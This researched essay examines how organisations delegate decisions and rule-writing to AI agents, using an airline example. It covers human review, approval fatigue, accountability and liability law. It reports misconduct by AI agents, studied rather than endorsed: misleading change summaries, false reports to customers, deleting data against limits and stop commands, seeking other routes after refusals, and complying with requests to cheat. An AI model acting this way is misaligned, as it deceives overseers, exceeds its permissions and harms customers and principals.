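Some of the most direct evidence on expertise comes from rubrics, lists of criteria for judging an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, reports a test in which models judged 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. Replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised the models' accuracy by an average of 27%. According to the survey, a poor rubric can be worse than none.

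Rubrics written by models mostly fall short by omitting criteria that experts include. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method, which started from high-level criteria written by people, recovered only 53.8% of what the experts' rubrics contained. One instruction in the test asked for an impossible solution that would "handle all cases". The human rubric rewarded honesty about what was feasible, while the model's rubric focused on form and the use of particular tools. *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine, where models captured some of the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria. Showing a model rubrics for similar questions brought its rubrics closer to the experts' in wording, but less so in meaning.

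These comparisons somewhat favour the experts because they use human work as the standard. A model would get no credit for recall if it thought of a useful criterion that the experts had missed. The 27% gain might also partly reflect agreement between the people who wrote the rubrics and the people who decided which answers were better. Even so, the omissions matter for an agent's written policy, because feasibility and safety limits are what a busy principal forgets to state.

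Asking the same model again doesn't help much either. The survey cites evidence that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ widely from those of other models, so a model's agreement with itself is weak evidence that a rule is right.

Software can narrow the gap without new data from people. The method in *Rubricon* (2026) selects the draft rubrics that best distinguish good answers from bad ones, adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. The resulting rubrics are better for evaluating and training models. The paper still recommends that experts always review them, and describes the time saved over writing rubrics from scratch as enormous. For a company's policy, this suggests that experts should supply the main criteria, let a model write the draft, and spend their time looking for what is missing.

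### The case for delegating more

Agents should be compared with real managers, who disagree with each other, as the two people who judged Borkakoty and colleagues' returns cases did. People are also slow, and a passenger stranded at midnight may prefer an imperfect answer now to a better one on Monday. People are sometimes less accurate too. Caputo, who wants firm limits on delegation, cites research suggesting that algorithms can improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions and that AI systems can diagnose better than many doctors. A company can also correct a fault in an algorithm once for every future case, which it can't do with a hundred employees.

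Reluctance to delegate isn't good evidence that a decision needs a person. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which people abandoned algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even though the algorithms still outperformed humans. They also cite a study of 844 work tasks. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. If delegation would lose 1 and a manager acting alone loses 4, insisting on the manager loses 3 more every time, and passengers bear part of that loss.

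This is a strong argument against keeping people just for their judgement. It can even support giving agents authority, since a manager who knows that an agent decides more consistently than she does has good reason to let it decide. But we can only show that an agent is more accurate if we have something to measure accuracy against. A later test can confirm a diagnosis, and a court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial. No comparable check would show whether an airline ought to compensate passengers who keep their bookings. Bail decisions also require deciding how much risk to the public justifies keeping someone in jail, which no prediction can settle.

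### Who should do what

The evidence supports roughly the following division of decisions between a person and an agent that works under an organisation's written policy. "Person" means someone with the relevant knowledge or authority, who may not be the agent's supervisor.

| Task | Who | Why | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Person | The principal has the right to choose them, and the agent knows less about what she wants | Only the principal's explicit permission for the agent to choose within limits; test results can inform her but can't replace it |
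| Weighing conflicts, such as generosity against cost | Person for new conflicts, agent for routine ones | Someone has to choose the weights, but an agent may apply them more consistently | The agent's rulings match those of the responsible person on new cases, including refusals, and she agrees to delegate |
| Interpreting law | Both | Agents find provisions and dates well, but some clauses support several readings and only a court or regulator can settle them | Agents predict later official rulings on disputed clauses as well as qualified lawyers do |
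| Drafting rules | Agent, from a person's main criteria | Models save a great deal of time but leave out things that experts include | Experts reviewing new drafts rarely find a serious omission |
| Finding gaps | Both | An agent can check every clause against many cases, while staff know about problems that no record contains | Agents find nearly all the gaps that staff later discover in live use |
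| Testing | Agent runs the tests, person sets the expected results | Running tests is repetitive, but the expected results define what counts as correct | Agent-written tests catch deliberately planted errors, including rules that are too loose, as often as expert-written ones |
| Approving exceptions | Person, unless she has authorised that type in advance | An exception departs from a rule that someone else had the right to make | Mistakes prove cheap and reversible, and the agent's choices match hers over a long period |

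## Does human review catch mistakes in delegated work?

An airline manager who must approve the exceptions her AI agent makes protects the airline only if she refuses the bad ones. To do that, she has to see the relevant facts, recognise the mistake and act before the agent does. Any of these steps can fail, and which one does depends largely on when the airline involves her.

### Five ways to involve a person

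The table applies five common designs to the airline's customer-service agent:

| Design | What the reviewer sees | What she can stop | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | One refund or certificate at a time | That action | A pattern across many cases |
| Approve each policy change | The new rule, ideally with cases it would affect | The rule, before it reaches customers | An agent that misapplies a sound rule |
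| Review samples | A few finished cases in full | Repeats of the same mistake | Rare mistakes |
| Escalate uncertain cases | The cases the agent flags | Those cases | Mistakes the agent makes confidently |
| Rehearse in simulation | The agent's behaviour with invented customers | The release of a faulty agent | Situations nobody thought to simulate |

Checking a random sample of cases happens too late to undo them, but it is a good way to find faulty rules. If a bad rule affects 5% of cases and the manager checks 20 random cases a day, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one affected case on the first day (1 − 0.95²⁰). But she would probably never see a mistake that happens once a year.

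Companies can combine these designs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The gate blocks some actions outright, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. It blocks safe actions if the categories are too broad, but overly fine categories need ongoing maintenance.

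Users can also write the rules for such a gate themselves, but this worked poorly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where the other designs gave better protection. Only 26 of the 140 rules that participants wrote decided anything in advance. The other 114 required the agent to ask at the time. Agents then took 148 actions that exceeded their tasks, 133 of which users had approved when asked. Participants had postponed the decision to probably the worst time, when they were busy with something else.

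### How DoubleAgents turns corrections into policies

DoubleAgents, the system that helps organise a seminar series, combines rehearsal, escalation and approval of each action. The agent summarises which speakers have replied and which dates are open, picks the policies that apply, and proposes a plan for the day with a short reason. The organiser approves or edits the plan, then the list of actions, then each email. He starts with six general policies covering matters such as when to follow up and when to give up on someone.

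The organiser's edits affect later work even if he never writes a rule. When he changes a plan or an email, a language model instructed not to guess his motives writes a brief description of the change. The agent receives these descriptions the next time it plans or drafts. In Long and colleagues' example, the organiser corrects the date format in one invitation, and the next draft uses the new format.

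The agent checks each incoming message against the current policies, and if none applies, it pauses and asks the organiser what to do. The system records his answer as a "stop hook" and turns it into a new policy. For example, after he allows one professor to speak over Zoom, the agent can accept the next such request without asking him. His decision about that professor then applies to every speaker unless he edits or deletes the policy.

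The arrangement depends on the agent recognising what its policies don't cover. On 100 test messages, its detector was right 93% of the time with both examples and the current policies, 88% with examples alone and 79% with neither. These accuracy figures don't distinguish unnecessary questions from missed cases, which are more serious because the organiser never hears about them. The agent was worse at choosing among existing policies, with a best F1 score of 0.70 when compared with the policies users had approved in 30 situations.

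Ten people, all daily users of AI, tried the system on two consecutive days. Each day they filled four seminar dates by corresponding with four simulated speakers. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting the agent draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, while their comfort with letting it also send them rose from about 3 to 4.3. Comfort with automatic sending hardly changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant explained that such emails usually concern matters the plan and policies don't cover.

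These ratings measure how comfortable participants felt. Nobody planted bad emails to see whether participants would catch them, so they could have become more comfortable without getting better at spotting mistakes. One participant said they now skimmed the other features because the system flagged problems, and another planned to spend less time reading replies one by one. Checking less is sensible if the detector works, but any mistakes it misses may then go unnoticed.

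Long and colleagues then used the system for three real events:

| Event | Length | Speakers invited |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn seminar, 2025 | 7 days | 10 |
| Workshop panel, 2025 | 4 days | 6 |
| Spring seminar, 2026 | 12 days | 11 |

Two PhD students ran the deployments, and one of them organised both seminars. Before the system emailed anyone, each student spent at least two hours running simulations with personas based on the real invitees. Once it began sending emails, they approved every action. Both said the system suited the work, and one said it saved a lot of time. But real correspondence raised situations that the simulations hadn't, so they kept adjusting the policies and the tone of the emails, and the seminar organiser had to run new simulations. The deployments show that organisers can use the system for real work, but not how many errors the approvals prevented.

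### An email without a preview

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found a similar unease about sending. They had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. After each task, the students rated seven items from 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

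Students' trust in the agent averaged 3.10 for the email task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks, and their wish to be asked averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students commented on the agent sending the email without showing them a draft. They could see its actions on the screen but could not read the email before it went out.

Pochampally and colleagues call the sending unauthorised, but that is too strong because the task told students to have the agent draft and send the email. One student acknowledged asking for this but still wanted the agent to pause for review. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email's position may have affected the ratings. The study also can't show how much watching the agent helps, because no group worked without watching. Even so, a reviewer who only watches can't stop an email that is sent before she has read it.

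The students' reactions suggest that agreeing to a task doesn't always mean agreeing to its last step. The assignment check had higher stakes than the email, but the agent only gave advice, which the students could check before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues think the difference is that an email reaches someone else and can't be recalled, although their design can't separate the two.

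### How often people say no

Researchers' doubts about human review predate AI agents that can send emails. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so requiring it can make a faulty system look acceptable. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

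Agents also give people more to review, because one that works for hours may ask permission hundreds of times. Approval fatigue sets in when people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

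The share of dangerous requests that people refuse is a better measure of how carefully they review than their overall approval rate, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve those. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work on a coding project. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

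Repetition made the testers worse at catching dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even at the start they missed about five out of six, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses.

Anthropic published these results to support the launch of the automated check. The testers weren't working on their own code, and developers with something to lose would presumably be more careful. The check also did worse on harder material. In the earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what an employee wanted, and Anthropic called it "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

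Approval requests sometimes give users too little information to make an informed decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do, with some reports involving both. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

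Habitual approval is also misleading evidence for an agent that learns from behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. An agent that treated these approvals as a preference would wrongly infer that people wanted changes they hadn't had time to read.

People who do check delegated work may still miss mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a coding agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects (faults that cause no obvious error). Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks instead of tests that would expose the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

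### Reviewing 200 changes a day

Suppose agents at a large company propose 200 changes a day to their own rules and notes, and 2% of them, or four a day, are harmful. A reviewer who looks at all 200 and catches 60% of the harmful ones misses 1.6 a day on average, or about 400 over 250 working days. She also gets little practice at rejecting changes, because 196 of the 200 should be approved.

At two minutes per change, she needs 400 minutes. Now suppose the company tests 160 low-risk changes automatically and sends her the other 40, so she has ten minutes for each. One of the four harmful changes is among the 160, and the tests catch such changes half the time. What happens next depends on how well she uses the extra time:

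| Arrangement | Harmful changes that pass each day |
|---|---|
| She reviews all 200 and catches 60% | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 |
| She reviews 40 and catches 90% | 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8 |
| She reviews 40 but still catches 60% | 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.7 |
| She catches 90%, but two harmful changes are sorted as low-risk | 1.0 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 |

Sorting the changes halves the number of mistakes that slip through if it makes her a much better reviewer. If her catch rate stays the same, the company is slightly worse off, because the tests catch a smaller share of mistakes than she did. The company therefore has to measure her catch rate rather than assume that a shorter queue improves it. It should also have someone review a sample of the 160, since otherwise nobody would discover if the sorting was wrong.

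An agent's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much review its work needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 200 items a day, they would review about 78 items from the first system and 59 from the second. Presumably the second system's mistakes were easier to pick out in advance.

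### Acceptable steps that add up to harm

A reviewer can judge every step correctly and still allow a bad outcome. For example, if an airline bans changes to basic economy tickets, a reviewer who approves a customer's cabin upgrade and later a flight change sees two permitted actions. The reviewer can't tell from either request whether the agent suggested the upgrade to get around the ban.

Policy changes can accumulate in the same way. If an agent proposes raising the $50 certificate by 10%, a manager may reasonably agree. After ten such proposals the certificate is worth about $130, an increase she might have refused if proposed all at once. She would notice the total increase if each proposal showed the original amount as well as the current one.

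Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that this mismatch is built into most agents. People authorise a task, the software checks individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. In one reported incident that Huang cites, a coding agent from Replit deleted 1,206 records of executives after eight days of acceptable work, despite limits that its user had written in capital letters. Huang points out that a log could contain 47 approvals without showing what outcome they were leading to. The argument rests on a few reported incidents, so it doesn't establish how common such failures are.

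*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only the finished work doesn't reliably catch agents' errors either, and that people need to supervise while the agent is working. One reason is that agents can misreport what they did. In Huyut's simulated bank, they sometimes told customers that they hadn't taken an action when they had. Software can help by monitoring the whole sequence of steps. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes fixed checkpoints for certain actions, plus reviews triggered by worrying patterns across steps, such as unusual behaviour or mounting costs.

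Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, applies the objection to an earlier stage, the choice of objective. In a hypothetical city, software sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, the extra patrols record more incidents, and the software sends more police again. An official who reviews each deployment finds nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the objective. Santoro therefore wants officials to set limits, before such a system runs, on what it may optimise. For the airline, this means reviewing certificates can't correct a bad decision about what the certificates are for.

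### Time, information and the power to refuse

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that many of these studies tested it under poor conditions. The reviewers had dozens of prompts, little context and strong reasons to keep going. On this view, review works when people have enough time, can see what matters and can refuse a change knowing that their refusal is binding.

Some evidence suggests that human review catches mistakes. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans arrive less often and describe the whole job, so people may give them more thought. The comparison is imperfect, because a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting one over a design choice isn't the same as catching a danger.

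Experienced users also seem to change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, but the data can't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

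Giving reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help them catch mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how to display an agent's work. The final design listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A company that judged the design only by speed and satisfaction would wrongly conclude that it had made review more reliable.

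Refusing a request also may not stop an agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying other routes until the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. In a case from Huang's essay, an agent kept deleting a Meta researcher's emails while she sent repeated stop commands from her phone, until she shut the program down herself. A refusal has to block every route to the result, and a stop button has to work without the agent's cooperation.

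The choice of reviewer probably matters as much as the conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI tended to improve results on tasks where people did better than the AI alone, and to worsen them where the AI did better. An automated check may well be better than a person at spotting a destructive command in the fiftieth prompt of the day, but the manager who knows what the airline promised is better placed to judge a new compensation rule, so she should spend her time on that.

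None of this is strong evidence that time, information and power together are enough. A direct test would mix known harmful changes into real work, give some reviewers better conditions than others, and count what each group caught. A company can run a small version on its own staff, as long as the planted changes can't take effect even if approved. The measured catch rate could then replace the 60% assumed above.

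## Who answers when a delegated change causes harm?

Suppose the airline lets its customer-service agent revise its own notes on the $50 certificate for delayed passengers. The written rule requires passengers to change their booking, so the agent refuses a gold member who kept hers. A tester at the agent's developer marks the refusal as a mistake. The agent then rewrites its note to cover "any confirmed delay" and sends a supervisor a one-line summary: "Certificates no longer depend on changing the booking." The supervisor approves it.

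The summary is true, but it omits that the agent has also dropped the requirement for membership, insurance or a business-class ticket. Over the next two weeks, the agent sends certificates to 400 passengers who don't qualify, at a cost of $20,000. The airline notices and cancels the unused ones, but by then some passengers have booked flights because of them.

### Accountability, blame and liability

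Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament, and it doesn't have to be the actor's principal. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and another body may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, can expose mismanagement but have to rely on parliament to act on it. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. On this definition, an airline that published all its agent's notes would be transparent but not yet accountable, since nobody in particular would have to read, question or judge them.

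An AI agent doesn't fit the actor's role well. It can produce an explanation on request, but the explanation may not be true. The airline can retrain it or switch it off, but that only repairs a fault, and somebody still has to explain why the agent had the power to change who gets paid.

Accountability also differs from causing the harm, moral blame and legal liability, though people often confuse it with them. The tester's feedback, the agent's new note and the supervisor's approval all helped to cause the payments, but that doesn't determine who should explain them. Moral blame depends on what a person knew and could have done. Legal liability means the law can make someone pay, and an employer may be liable for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong itself. Similarly, the manager who owns the compensation rule may have to explain how it changed, and her superiors may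 still conclude that she isn't to blame.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so the operator takes over both control and responsibility. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

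When a machine changes its own rules while it operates, its manual no longer describes how it behaves. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its designer must allow them. Matthias thinks society will keep using such machines because simpler ones can't do the same work, and that it therefore has to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

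This argument applies only partly to the airline's agent. Matthias notes that when a system stores its knowledge as explicit rules, people can inspect and correct them at any time. The agent's revised note is a sentence of ordinary English, but the language model that wrote it is a neural network, and Matthias says people can learn what such a network contains only by testing its behaviour. So nobody could have predicted that the agent would drop the eligibility conditions on this occasion, but anyone who read the note could have seen that they were missing. The responsibility gap is therefore much narrower for changes to a written policy than for changes to the model itself.

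Critics of the gap reply that designers and deployers remain responsible for choosing to use such a machine. The airline didn't know which rule its agent would get wrong, but it had good reason to expect some mistakes, and it still let the agent spend money. Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he says statistics on how well most lifts perform don't settle who is responsible when one fails.

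He is right about blame for a single mistake, but accountability requires less than blame does. An airline can't predict which suitcases it will lose, yet it answers for every one and can explain what it did to keep the number down. This argument is weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. In such cases, Matthias notes, society sometimes spreads the cost through insurance or taxes instead of looking for someone to blame.

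### Control and misplaced blame

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have "meaningful human control" over an autonomous system only if it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

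The airline's agent fails both. It responded to one tester's correction but not to the airline's reasons for limiting certificates to certain passengers. As for tracing, the supervisor accepted responsibility by approving the change, but she didn't understand it. The rule owner understood who should qualify but didn't know the agent had changed the eligibility rules. The developer understood the agent but not the airline's aims. The airline could have met the tracing condition by sending the full change to the rule owner, who would then have had both the knowledge and the duty to answer for it.

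Without such an arrangement, the blame may fall on the supervisor. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in her position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person working near an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the system and the companies behind it. Because the supervisor's name is on the approval, an investigation could easily stop with her. That outcome would satisfy Bovens's definition, since an actor would have explained herself to a forum and faced consequences, but she would be the wrong actor, or at least not the only one who should answer for the harm.

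ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes Donna Wilczek, a product executive at the software company Basware: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for its design, while a reviewer answers only for decisions they can actually make.

This doesn't entirely excuse the supervisor. She knew she was approving a change to a rule about money after reading only one line. If she could have opened the full note with a click, it is fair to ask why she didn't. But if she had 200 such changes to approve that day, whoever gave her that workload should answer that question.

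| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent sometimes drops conditions when it rewrites a rule, especially after vague feedback | Test for rules that are too generous, and show reviewers the old and new wording |
| Airline | An agent that could issue certificates was also revising the rule for issuing them | Cap the payments, and decide who must approve changes to eligibility |
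| Rule owner | Which passengers should qualify | Reject the new wording, if anyone had shown it to her |
| Supervisor | The rule was changing, and she had seen only a summary | Ask for the full note or refuse to approve the change |
| Passenger | Probably nothing, unless she had read the airline's policy | Very little, provided she told the truth about her booking |

The airline had the most control, because it decided what the agent could change, who had to approve the changes and how much money was at risk. The developer would bear more responsibility if it designed the misleading summary or told the airline that the agent preserved existing conditions. Jerry Caviston, the head of the software company Archive360, tells ITPro that a business can't give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor, although a vendor may share responsibility for a defect. Vendors have an interest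 in this view, but it fits the airline's case.

### Vague goals and dishonest results

Everyone in the example so far has acted in good faith, but delegation can also help people benefit from conduct they would be ashamed to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so honest reports would earn 35 cents on average and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

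In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 people at random either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked a set of honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
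| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they had, and their results were very similar.

The last figure somewhat overstates the cheating, because the dial had seven positions and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the rolls. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people using the dial cheated as much as they could.

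The researchers explain the pattern by the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who cheats by writing rules has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one. Someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" gets the same money but can tell herself that she asked only for profit and the machine chose the method. The explanation is plausible, but when Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions, they found no clear pattern, so the experiments don't confirm it.

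An agent that infers unstated wishes could make this easier still, because the principal doesn't have to turn a dial. Suppose a manager tells the airline's agent to keep compensation costs down. The agent stops mentioning certificates to passengers who qualify, costs fall, and the manager praises the results. If the agent learns from her praise, it will conclude that she doesn't want eligible passengers told about the certificates, and it may be right. She benefits without having given any instruction that someone could point to.

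Better inference therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the principal may want something unacceptable. One remedy is for the agent to state its inference and get the manager's approval before acting on it. This would turn the vague goal back into an explicit rule, and people in the experiments were far more honest when they had to write rules. Few managers would sign a rule that said "Don't tell eligible passengers about certificates." The experiments didn't test agents that infer wishes, though, and even the rule-writers were less honest than people who reported their own rolls. Köbis and colleagues similarly advise against interfaces that make it easier for principals to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

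In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. In the die-rolling task, participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a second task, participants had to declare their earnings and pay a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

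The agents themselves differed much more. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4 complied far more often than people did:

| Task | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Most of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they could earn a bonus for following instructions. A company that replaces its staff with AI agents may therefore lose a check on misconduct that it didn't know it had. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, which worked better than general reminders about fairness. But a company can write such a specific ban only if it has already thought of the misconduct. The models tested, which also included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

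The researchers say one advantage of delegation is that instructing a machine may leave more evidence than instructing a person. There is also some evidence that delegation doesn't make everyone involved less considerate. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people behaved about as generously whether the other person had chosen to let a language model decide for them or the model had taken over at random. That result is about people who deal with the agent, so it doesn't contradict the findings about those who instruct it.

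### What the law says

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid paying for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to another page of the website, which said they couldn't apply after travelling. The airline refused a refund.

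Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The member found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

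The decision still depended on negligence. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked or provide a copy of the contract terms it cited, so the case doesn't show how a company with evidence of careful testing would fare. Business Law Today also points out that the ruling isn't a court decision.

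A passenger who booked a flight because of a $50 certificate could make a similar argument against the airline in our example. She would have to show that she reasonably relied on the certificate and lost money when the airline cancelled it. The $20,000 is mostly the airline's own loss, and Moffatt doesn't help divide that loss between the airline and the developer. The tribunal decided who owed the customer money without asking which employee or supplier had made the mistake.

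California has since ruled out one version of Air Canada's argument. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. According to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the section prevents defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defence that the AI acted autonomously. The law defines AI to include systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", so it seems to cover agents that infer what their principals want. The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and GovBuddy's *AB 316* notes that most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

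The law removes the defence that "the agent did it", but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. According to CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. A developer can therefore still use a form of Matthias's argument, that nobody could have known what the agent would do. How much the law changes will depend on how readily courts accept this argument.

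The European Union is changing its rules on defective products, under which an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers software. It has been in force since December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* says the new rules apply only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, so in October 2026 they don't yet apply to any agent.

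The European Commission's original proposal for the Directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, included a product's ability to keep learning after deployment among the circumstances for judging whether it is defective, and the final text kept the idea. But the Directive compensates only natural persons, so the airline couldn't use it to recover its $20,000. The passengers couldn't use it either, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. The Directive would matter more if an agent adjusted someone's medication or deleted their family photographs.

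### Are existing management and law enough?

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether holding AI agents accountable "requires new management approaches". The Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% agreed or strongly agreed and 25% disagreed. The panelists were invited experts, not the 1,221 executives the two organisations surveyed that spring, so the percentages don't show what managers in general think.

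Those who agreed mostly pointed to speed and autonomy. Shelley McKinley, GitHub's chief legal officer, said companies had not designed their workflows for the speed and scale of AI, and would need new ways to trace decisions and intervene in them. Another argument was that companies have to spell out for an agent the limits that an employee and her manager would leave to judgement.

On the other side, Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, said managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai pointed out that society already governs fast and complex systems such as aviation and nuclear power, and saw calls for new models as a way to avoid naming a responsible person. Some of the disagreement was about the question, which could suggest that the agent should be accountable.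 Steven Vosloo of UNICEF replied that software can't be accountable, and that the people who make and deploy it are.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) gives the best answer to Dias's comparison with employees. An employee who signs off on a change has legal and professional duties, and the company can question and discipline her. An agent's approval doesn't make anyone responsible unless the company has arranged that it will. Agents also produce work faster than people can review it in meetings and audits, outsiders can steer them by planting text in what they read, and they tend to sound just as confident when they lack good grounds. Dykstra accepts that delegating to people is risky too, but companies have had a long time to build safeguards around it.

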